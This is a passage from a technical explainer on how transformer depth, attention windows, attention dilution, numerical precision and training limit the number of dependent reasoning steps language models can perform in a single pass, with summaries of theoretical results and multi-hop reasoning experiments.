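The count at the end is 1. The second layer attends to the latest opening bracket with the same count, which is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be ")". This works at any nesting depth because once a bracket with that count closes, only a newer opening bracket can bring the count back up to that level. The two layers need about log n bits of precision, but no extra width for deeper nesting.

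A model can find the matching bracket just by counting, whatever the other brackets contain. But in the cup grammar, each higher unit depends on exactly which units lie below it, so the model has to combine their contents. Yao and colleagues also note that in natural language, clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

### When longer dependence needs no extra layers

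In a Markov source of order k, the probability of each symbol depends only on the k symbols before it. A larger k means longer dependence. The model doesn't know the probabilities in advance, so it has to estimate them from the text it is reading. Consider this sequence, with k = 2:

> A B C A B D A B C A B

The last two symbols are A B. Earlier in the sequence, C followed A B twice and D followed it once, so the model should give C a probability of 2/3.

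Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, in *Transformers on Markov data* (2024), prove that three layers with one head each are enough for any k:

1. The first layer summarizes the last k symbols at each position as a weighted sum, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. For the three symbols A B A, the total is 1 + 4 = 5 for A and 2 for B. No other string of three symbols gives these totals.
2. The second layer adds the same kind of summary for the k symbols before each position.
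3. At the last position, the third layer looks for earlier positions whose preceding k symbols match the final k. It averages the symbols found there, which gives the estimated probabilities.

Layer normalization scales all the summaries to the same length, so the attention score is highest exactly when two summaries match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) improves the result to two layers with one head each. Rajaraman and colleagues show that with a single layer, even for k = 3, the number of heads plus the width would have to grow almost in proportion to n.

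Using fewer layers requires more precision. The summary must be different for every possible string of k symbols, so each number needs roughly k + log n bits. The 16 or 32 bits of practical models are too few for a long window. For models without layer normalization or nonlinear feed-forward networks, Rajaraman and colleagues instead use ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers, or ten for k = 1,000, and each layer doubles the window.

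In experiments, two-layer models learned sources of order 4, and three-layer models learned sources of order 8, the highest order tested. Earlier studies had suggested that models this shallow would need about k heads to learn a source of order k.

| Source | Layers that suffice | What else must grow |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar with D levels | D, plus 5D + 7 feed-forward layers | Width, with the number of tree shapes |
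| Brackets nested at most D deep | 2 | Precision, with log n |
| Markov source of order k | 2 | Precision, with k + log n |

In a Markov source, the k relevant symbols always come directly before the one to predict. The model can therefore collect them all at once, without needing the result of one lookup to locate the next.

### The cost of a simpler approximation

No theorem guarantees that an ordinary transformer with too few layers will learn the best approximation it can represent, but such transformers often fail only partially. In the experiment with alternating blocks, decoders with one layer too few still got 22% to 77% of the strings completely right.

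A low average loss can hide the fact that such a model hasn't learned the full rule. In the lamp example, the pairwise model's loss is on average only 0.08 bits per lamp higher than that of a model that has learned the full rule. But for each lamp with reversed wiring, it is 6.6 bits higher, because the pairwise model gives the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

Such rare cases are more likely to appear in long inputs. If a text describes 100 independent lamps, there is a 63% chance that at least one has reversed wiring. The model will usually answer a question about a single lamp correctly, but it will often be wrong when the answer depends on all 100.

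Researchers can look for this problem by testing the exceptional cases separately. For the lamps, they would test only texts with reversed wiring, where the pairwise model's accuracy drops from 99% to zero. A low score could also result from too few reversed lamps in the training data.

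## Failures on long inputs that have causes other than depth

A model with enough layers and training data for a task can still fail on longer inputs. Its attention may not reach the relevant tokens, or may give them too little weight. Rounding may erase small differences, and the model may be unable to produce some long answers. These failures can look like a shortage of layers, but they have different remedies.

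### Windows and fading influence

To save computation on long inputs, many models restrict some layers to a window of the latest w tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive how far information can travel through such layers. In one layer, a position can read from at most w − 1 positions back. The vectors there may already contain information from another w − 1 positions back, so the greatest distance after L layers is

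$$L(w-1)$$

With an attention window of 2,048 tokens, each token attends to itself and the 2,047 tokens before it, so 40 layers can reach back 81,880 tokens. Even a single lookup from one end of a 1,048,576-token input to the other would need 513 such layers.

The useful range is shorter because every layer averages. Suppose each layer spreads its weight evenly over a window centred on the current position. Each layer then moves a token's influence by a random distance with a variance of about w²/12. Variances of independent moves add up, so after L layers the spread is

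$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,w^2}{12}}\approx0.29\,w\sqrt L$$

An input's influence on an output follows a bell-shaped pattern over distance, and quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the pattern's width. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in image networks, where the influence covers only a fraction of the theoretical range.

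The argument also works for layers without a sharp window. *SoLA-Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models the influence of a linear attention layer as fading with distance Δ as $e^{-\lambda|\Delta|}$. Each layer adds 2/λ² to the variance of this spread. With λ = 0.01, influence falls to 1% at about 460 tokens after one layer, 1,700 after 16 layers and 3,400 after 64. In a six-layer image classifier, replacing one linear layer with full attention raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.0%. But six layers of full attention reached only 81.5%, so range was not the only factor.

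MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes the stronger claim that, with residual connections, the range of a windowed model is a small multiple of the window size w at any depth. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) summarizes the argument. If each layer keeps a share α of the old vector and takes 1 − α from the window, influence that crosses k windows shrinks to about (1 − α)ᵏ. For α = 0.9, 1% remains after two windows.

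This calculation leaves out the number of routes, which grows with depth because the k hops can happen in any k of the L layers. In a decoder, each hop goes back w/2 on average, so the average total distance is (1 − α)Lw/2, which is 1.6 windows for 32 layers and 3.2 for 64. The range stops growing with depth only if each layer's share, 1 − α, shrinks as 1/L.

DeLise and Cromelin measured how much information survives in practice. They gave five models a secret code followed by neutral text, and let every layer keep only the latest 512 positions. The models then had to pick the code from four options, so guessing gives 25%. The second column below shows accuracy as soon as the code's own position was out of reach. The third shows accuracy eight tokens later, in a version with a longer introduction to the code.

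| Model | Just out of reach | Eight tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |

In theory, each layer extends the reach by 511 tokens, but three of the five models lost much of the information within about ten layers. The two best models have windowed layers in their published designs. Training with windows may have taught them to pass information along, though the experiment doesn't test this.

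Most designers avoid the problem by mixing windowed and full-attention layers. Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three windowed layers and one full layer. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses the same ratio but starts with a full layer, so the input to every windowed layer already contains information from the whole text. Replacing full layers with windowed ones still hurt performance, but giving the windowed layers more key and value heads largely fixed this.

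### Attention spread over too many tokens

Full attention can reach every token, but its weights must sum to one. If all scores for an input of n tokens lie between −A and A, no token can receive a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. Hahn (2019) uses this bound in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* to prove that changing any one token except the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n.

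The proof goes layer by layer. After the first layer, the vector at the changed token may be very different, but every other vector has changed only by an amount of order 1/n. When the next layer averages over all the vectors, the one large change gets a weight of order 1/n and the many small changes average to order 1/n, so the other vectors again change only by order 1/n. Each layer makes the constant larger, but the number of layers is fixed, so the bound remains of order 1/n.

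Flipping one bit changes whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, but it barely changes the model's output when the string is long. The model's predictions therefore approach guessing as the string grows, as they do in Chiang and Cholak's two-layer construction. Hahn notes that this limit doesn't apply if the number of layers or heads, or the size of the weights, can grow with the string's length.

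Hahn proves a stronger limit for attention that reads only the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small fraction of the tokens can make every head attend to those tokens. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining tokens, however long the input is.

How soon dilution matters depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured this gap in the heads of Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69 and the maximum 14.78. If one token has the top score and all others have the lowest, a gap of δ gives that token a weight of

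$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+n-1}$$

| Tokens (n) | Weight with the average gap | Weight with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.03% | 71% |

An average attention head cannot single out one token among thousands, but the sharpest head could still do so among a million. Both figures are best cases, because real inputs also contain tokens with intermediate scores.

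Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights when they were too spread out raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%.

For one of n tokens to keep half of the attention weight, the gap between its score and the others' has to be ln(n − 1). That is about 14 for a million tokens and rises by only 0.7 each time n doubles. Some models therefore multiply their scores by a factor that grows with length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that the critical growth rate is log n. If the factor grows more slowly, the tokens become alike, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical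 Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right rate depends on how many tokens have scores close to the top one, which is why earlier analyses disagreed.

A token's influence also depends on its position. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) bounds this influence by adding up all the paths from the token to the final vector, each weighted by the attention along it. In a three-layer decoder, the last token has one path, while a token ten places earlier has 66. This difference may explain why Gemini 1.5, when asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, answered "one" once the string had about 300 digits. It did much better at naming the first digit when the zero came first.

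Newer work suggests that for simple lookups, the content of the extra text matters more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five models with up to 3 billion parameters on statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96–100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens when the surrounding text was neutral, but fell to 11–21% when similar statements appeared in the same places. The share of attention on the right statement predicted the errors far better than length did.

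However, some of the similar statements gave the river a different code, and a 32,000-token input contained about 50 of these. The question then has no single right answer, so accuracy would drop even with perfect attention. Accuracy stayed at 97–100% in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that had no such contradictions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much similar statements that don't contradict the code would lower accuracy in longer inputs.

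*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) estimates that a distractor similar to the target can attract hundreds of times as much attention as an unrelated one. If 10% of the distractors are similar, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. At a million tokens, even distractors that each attract little attention may together attract a lot. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed searches at that scale to diluted attention, and tests a remedy that first narrows the documents to a shortlist.

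### Small numbers that round to zero

Spreading attention over many tokens makes each weight small, and rounding can turn small weights into zero. Suppose a model stores attention weights with 8 bits after the binary point. It can represent only multiples of 1/256, so any weight below 1/512 rounds to zero. A head that weights more than 512 tokens equally would return zero, whatever their values. With 16 bits, this happens beyond 131,072 tokens.

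Floating-point formats can represent much smaller numbers, but they keep only a few significant digits. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight significant bits, so a running count of ones would stop at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Models usually keep such sums in 32 bits, where the count would stop only at about 16.8 million.

Barbero and colleagues found a related effect in Gemma 7B. They compared the model's final vectors for two strings of ones whose lengths differed by one. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the smallest the model's number format could represent. A model can't count the ones correctly if both strings lead to the same vector. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

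Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, prove that losing a single bit of precision can make a task impossible for one layer. The task is to check whether two strings of 2p − 1 bits match. With a suitable encoding of the input, one layer can do this with p bits of fixed-point precision, but not with p − 1. In their construction, the numerator of the attention average compares the first halves of the strings, and the denominator compares the second halves. For p = 8, the strings have 15 bits, but with 7 bits of precision, a numerator and a denominator hold only 14 bits in total. This is too few by the earlier argument about Alice's message.

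In this theorem, the strings to compare have a fixed size, and any number of blank tokens may follow them. The theorem therefore limits how much a layer can compare at once and doesn't predict a decline as the input grows. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why storing a model's numbers with fewer bits lowers accuracy. In one example they cite, 8-bit storage lowered BERT's average score on a set of language tests from 84.06% to 79.61%. But those tests depend on the meaning of sentences and don't require exact matching, so the connection to the theorem is weak. Rounding also lowers accuracy more when a few of a model's internal values are unusually large.

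### Sequences that no prompt can produce

The answer can also be too long for the prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, count the sequences that a model can write if it always chooses the most probable next token. They let the prompt consist of m arbitrary vectors, which need not correspond to words. If the model can distinguish 2ᵖ values of each coordinate, there are at most $2^{pdm}$ different prompts, and so at most that many outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are $V^N$ sequences of length N. Some of them are therefore out of reach when

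$$N>\frac{pd}{\log_2V}\,m$$

For d = 1,024, p = 16 and V = 131,072, the limit is about 964 output tokens per prompt vector. Beyond that length, each extra token divides the maximum share of sequences that are reachable by V. The formula doesn't depend on the number of layers.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze several models and searched for one to five vectors that would make them reproduce a given text exactly. Success was high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of vectors, m (R² = 0.999 for passages from books and 0.995 for random tokens), and was greater for book passages than for random tokens. The simplest version of the formula overestimated the growth for book passages by a factor of 8 to 20, and a refined version by a factor of 5 to 11. The true gap may be smaller, because the search can miss vectors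 that work.

Copying differs because the prompt contains the whole string and grows with it. Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that varied by model, then fell abruptly. They connect this drop to a second theorem, by which a model can produce only a finite number of sequences, however long its prompts are. The theorem assumes that the model can't distinguish prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution.

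That theorem can't explain failures at ordinary lengths, because for the model in the example above, it guarantees unreachable sequences only beyond about 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ tokens. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a copying method that works only near the lengths they saw in training.

### Telling the causes apart

Two experiments on the same pointer list can separate most of these causes. The first adds irrelevant text between the facts while keeping the number of hops fixed. The second changes only the number of hops in the question.

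| Cause | More irrelevant text, same hops | More hops, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | No change | Sharp drop beyond a certain number of hops |
| Restricted attention | Drop once a needed fact is out of range | Little change if all facts are within range |
| Diluted attention | Gradual decline, faster with similar facts | Gradual decline as errors accumulate |
| Low precision | Decline that higher precision reverses | Gradual decline as errors accumulate |
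| Limited outputs | No change if the answer is short | No change if the answer is short |

The added text has to stay visible to the model. Some researchers hide it from attention and keep the original position numbers so that only the distance changes. In Liu's test at 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral text reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 96–99% to 48–54%, probably because the model had never seen such gaps in position numbers during training. Running the first experiment twice, once with neutral text and once with extra pointer facts that don't contradict the original ones, also helps.

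Accuracy can fall as the number of hops grows even when a model has enough layers, because errors accumulate. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, four hops succeed 81% of the time and eight hops 66%. Varying both the number of hops and the amount of surrounding text helps distinguish a depth limit from dilution. If depth is the limit, accuracy should drop at the same number of hops whether the list is surrounded by 1,000 or 100,000 tokens of neutral text, whereas dilution should make it drop at fewer hops in the longer text.

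A drop at a fixed number of hops could also occur because the training data rarely contained longer chains. Comparing models that differ only in depth can test this. If the number of layers is the limit, the drop should occur at more hops in the deeper models.

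## How many dependent steps trained language models manage in a single pass

Models that differ only in depth are easiest to compare when they are small, because researchers can train many of them and control every fact in their training data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* takes this approach, using invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and questions that chain them together, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model has to answer immediately, without writing down the intermediate names. It must also store the facts in its weights, whereas the pointer list is given in the prompt.

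### Small models trained to chain facts

The larger version of the task has 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations such as instructor and teacher. Each relation links every person to a random person in the next group, and every question starts in the first group. The training data contain all the single facts but only some of the questions. The test uses questions left out of training.

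A 12-layer GPT-2 model, trained from scratch, learned two, three and four hops almost perfectly, but only with rapidly growing amounts of data:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four, compared with about 1% for guessing. The required data grew tenfold with each hop, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold.

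The models need this much training data mostly because there are so many different combinations of relations. When every four-hop question used the same first two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough, although each question still chained four facts. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less.

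To test the effect of depth, the researchers trained models with two to five layers on a smaller version with 250 people and 10 relations. Each model got as much data as a 12-layer model needs for the same number of hops. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

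The models needed three layers to reach 90% on two hops, four on three hops and five on four hops. The shallower models might have done better with more data, but the pattern is one extra layer per hop. The doubling method would save layers on long chains, but it is impractical here because a layer would need to hold an answer for every person to combine "teacher of" with "instructor of" before the name is known.

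The 12-layer model also worked through the chain in order. The researchers replaced its vector at the last token, one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that differed in one intermediate name. Changing the first intermediate name had the most effect in layer 1, and changing the second did in layers 2 and 3. Later names mattered in higher layers.

The paper also proves a lower bound on depth. For some sets of relations, a decoder that follows k hops must have

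$$L\ge\frac{k}{8Hdp}$$

In the proof, which again involves Alice and Bob, Alice has the relations, which come first in the question, and Bob has the person's name. Because of the causal mask, Alice's vectors don't depend on the name. If the attention weights don't depend on it either, she can send every weighted sum that Bob will need in one message of 4LHdp bits. Bob could use the same message for any name, so it must determine the function that the entire chain of relations computes. The paper constructs two relations whose chains of length k produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different functions. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits, which gives the bound.

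This proof depends on the assumption that attention ignores the name. The researchers consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way for name-dependent attention to help, but they leave open whether the proof could work without it.

Even with this assumption, the bound is too weak to explain the experiment. With GPT-2's 12 heads, width of 768 and 16-bit precision, 8Hdp is about 1.2 million. The theorem requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, while the trained models needed five layers for chains of four hops.

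### Chains of facts in the prompt

Detkov and colleagues tested general language models with reasoning switched off. They used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, to build questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" In the version mentioned earlier, the prompt includes the facts under invented names, so the model can't rely on memory.

Accuracy was high at three hops but fell quickly after that. Kimi answered 99% of the questions correctly at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek's accuracy had fallen to chance by five hops and Nemotron's by six. If each lookup failed independently at the rate seen up to three hops, Kimi would have scored about 98% at six. The later hops must therefore have been much harder for it than the earlier ones.

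Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained a complete lookup table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

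The random networks that Detkov and colleagues used were much harder. This table gives the results for the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models:

| Task | One hop | More hops |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a node is exactly k hops away | 93–100% | 49–56% at three hops |
| Name a node exactly k hops away | 99–100% | 9–40% at two hops, 12–24% at three |
| Count the nodes exactly k hops away | 43–69% | at most 16% from two hops on |
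| List all nodes exactly k hops away | 71–100% | at most 12% from two hops on |

The other 12 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern. Some of these scores are no better than guessing. Random yes-or-no answers would be right half the time. By a rough calculation, in a network of this size and density, about 14% of nodes are exactly two hops from a typical starting node and about 24% are exactly three hops away. Naming a node at random would therefore match the best three-hop score in the table.

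But these tasks require more than a chain of lookups, and counting was difficult even at one hop, so the plain chains are a better measure of how many dependent steps a model can perform.

The large models correctly answered every two-hop question about a plain chain in the prompt. Smaller models with less training can't do this reliably. In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, where guessing gives 33.3%, the best transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. These models have 32 layers and cost roughly $100,000 each to train. Every model with 1.3 or 3 billion parameters stayed within five points of guessing.

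All of these models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, so finding a fact in the text was not the problem. Changing the wording or the kind of fact didn't help, and neither did using designs that mix attention with recurrent layers. The models had only general pretraining, and the paper suggests that larger models trained on more data may well do better.

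### Chains of facts recalled from memory

Testing chains of remembered facts takes more care, because a model may produce the answer without following the chain. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" could answer correctly without recalling her birth year. They therefore exclude questions whose starting name and answer may have appeared together in the training text.

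Detkov and colleagues take a similar precaution. They leave out any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. They also count only chains for which the model answers each single-fact question correctly. Even so, the models correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

Models were most accurate when they had the facts both in the prompt and in memory. At six hops, accuracy was 36–71% when the prompt stated the facts with real names, 4–29% when it used invented names, and 2–6% when the model had only its memory.

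Greenblatt tested closed models on questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" The model had to begin its reply with the answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Newer models did better, especially with filler text after the question. The filler was a count from 1 to 300, which gave the model extra positions to compute at but no information about the answer.

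| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

At four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the results.

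A related test separates the number of facts from the number of dependent steps. When asked for the sum of two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 86%. The model can recall both numbers in parallel. When asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the sum, they were right 36% and 7% of the time. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but the main difference was one more lookup, which depended on the sum.

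The limit has continued to rise. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions, with no reasoning tokens recorded. On a selection of problems where Sol did badly throughout, Astra did well on some and badly on others.

### How language models use their layers

If a model follows a chain one hop at a time, longer chains should use more of its layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for signs of this in Llama and Qwen models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems.

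The residual connection lets researchers skip a layer by leaving out what it would add to the running vector. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Layers in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Layers in the second half affected later layers much less, although skipping one changed the final prediction about as much as skipping a layer in the first half. The second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction separately, with little use of one another's results.

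In another version, they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that later tokens hardly use what most of those layers compute at earlier tokens.

Another experiment replaced a single token's vector at a chosen layer with an average vector that carries no specific information. If the answer changes, the model still needed that token's information at that layer. In a multi-step arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and then none of them did, even though the numbers for the last step should matter in later layers than those for the first. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the model again had little effect.

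A broader test used the average position of the layers that influence later tokens, weighted by each layer's influence. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in MQuAKE, a collection of questions about real facts that take up to four hops. The test had only 20 examples at each level. We also wouldn't expect a model to use more layers on chains it can't follow, so the result doesn't show how models solve the chains they can follow.

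To find out what extra layers add, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's vector from the shallower model's. If the deeper model performed new kinds of computation, those should be hard to predict. The layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The deeper model therefore seems to spread the same kind of work over more layers. However, a computation that it performs only rarely might not show up in the average prediction error.

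*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines effective depth as the number of layers before a model switches from building up information to refining its prediction. One sign of the switch is that layers stop cancelling parts of the running vector and begin to reinforce it. On school mathematics problems, this happened 69–75% of the way through the instruction-tuned models of all four sizes. Effective depth didn't consistently rise on harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

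The number of layers that appear to do only refinement depends on the measure. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cancelling stops 73% of the way through the layers on those problems. By another measure, based on when the leading candidates for the next token begin to match the final ones, the switch to refinement comes 94% of the way through. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

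Individual tokens vary more. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used small decoders that other researchers had trained to study four open models. Each decoder converts one layer's vector into a prediction of the next token. Predictions from early layers are mostly guesses based on word frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, the first layer's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third for the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these guesses.

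Predictions of function words and punctuation settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. In multi-token answers to factual questions, the first token took more layers than the rest. In multiple-choice tests, the first half of the model raised the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking, and the second half chose among them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions. This is compatible with a constant effective depth, because a prediction can settle early or late while each layer keeps the same role.

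### Hops that appear out of order

The small models trained on chains looked up one name after another, but large models don't always show this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions. They inserted a vector from inside the model into a different prompt that led the model to describe the vector in words, and recorded the earliest layer at which each name in the chain appeared.

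On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order, with the intermediate name appearing at the subject's position around layer 5 on average and the answer at the last token around layer 10. On four-hop questions, however, the final answer appeared at the last token around layer 4, before the first intermediate name appeared at the subject's position between layers 5 and 6. This order would be impossible if the model needed each name to find the next.

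Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts related to the question at once, and later layers select from them. An answer that appears early would then be more like an educated guess than the result of a chain of dependent steps.

Shortcuts in the questions could produce such guesses. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions (41%) for which it knew every individual fact. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested got at most 12% of that study's four-hop chains right from memory. The tests differ in other ways too, but MQuAKE probably contains many questions that a model can answer without following the whole chain. The unusual order may therefore be typical of shortcuts, while models still work through genuine chains hop by hop.

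### Why models manage so few steps

A lack of layers explains the failures of models with two to five layers, since adding layers fixed them, but it is a much weaker explanation for large models. When the facts are in the prompt, looking up one fact per layer takes about seven layers for six hops, and doubling the number of hops covered at each layer can reduce this to four. Most large open models have at least 40 layers, and the 8-billion-parameter models that struggled with two hops have 32. The large models that failed therefore did so at far fewer hops than their depth allows in theory.

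Depth could still be the limit in practice if each hop takes many layers. A 60-layer model that used ten layers per hop could make only six hops. None of these studies compares large models that differ only in depth, so they can't rule this out.

Another possible cause is that the facts needed for a later step are stored in layers the model has already passed. Suppose a model identifies the director of *Jaws* in layer 20, but the weights that store his birth year are in layer 10. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model can't go back to look up the year. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier studies improved multi-hop answers by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, which lets the model use the layers in between a second time.

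Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, calculate how expensive it is to avoid this problem. They consider N people, R relations and chains of k hops, and give two constructions with k layers:

1. Every layer has its own lookup table for all N × R facts. With 500 people and 20 relations, that is 10,000 facts in each layer.
2. Each person's initial vector already contains the answers to all possible chains that start from that person. With 20 relations, there are 400 such chains of two hops and 160,000 of four hops, and the vector's width has to grow in proportion.

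Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if the initial vectors are too small to hold the answers, the other weights must store a large amount of information. Their proof sets a minimum only for the total, so it doesn't show that every layer needs its own copy of the facts.

The location of stored facts can explain why models' accuracy at two hops is 37–64% from memory but 100% from the prompt. But every layer can read the prompt through attention, so the location of stored facts doesn't explain why accuracy with the facts in the prompt had fallen by the time questions reached six hops, or why models did poorly on the birth-year test, where the prompt also contained all the facts.

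The remaining explanation is that training rarely rewards a model for combining facts in a single pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, show how this can also determine where a model stores facts. They trained an eight-layer model on many single facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. They then tested new two-hop questions:

| Fact used for the first hop | Fact used for the second hop | Result |
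|---|---|---|
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen in two-hop questions | Learned |
| Seen only on its own | Seen in two-hop questions | Learned, but later in training |
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen only on its own | Never learned |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Never learned |

The model had computed the intermediate name by layer 5. For questions about a single fact, it had also computed the answer by then. The upper layers only had to convert that answer into an output, and a simple linear map could predict their final result almost perfectly. The model therefore did not have to store a fact in the upper layers if the fact appeared only on its own, but the second hop had to look it up there.

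Two changes that added no depth supported this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers directly on the missing facts, which greatly improved performance on the failing cases. In a separate model, they made the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, so the lookups learned for the first hop were also available for the second. That model succeeded on all four kinds of question.

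Larger models show a similar difference. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with one from ordinary text. The ordinary fact has probably appeared in more contexts, perhaps including some that already required the model to combine it with others.

Training is also the best explanation for the weak results on the birth-year test, since missing facts and too few layers are both unlikely causes. *Physics of Language Models* points out that models with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn multi-hop lookups from data designed to teach them. It recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, because models may need long additional training to learn such skills later.

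Csordás and colleagues found some evidence that training affects how models use depth. When they trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, the models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in models that weren't also trained to predict the text of the question. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model produced no such change on most examples.

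## Ways to add sequential steps: written reasoning, repeated layers and padding

A model that fails at six hops in a single pass may succeed if it writes down each name before looking up the next. This method, called chain of thought, lets a fixed stack of layers perform more sequential steps. Looping adds sequential steps within a single pass by running the same layers several times. Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which lets the model do more computation in parallel but adds no sequential steps.

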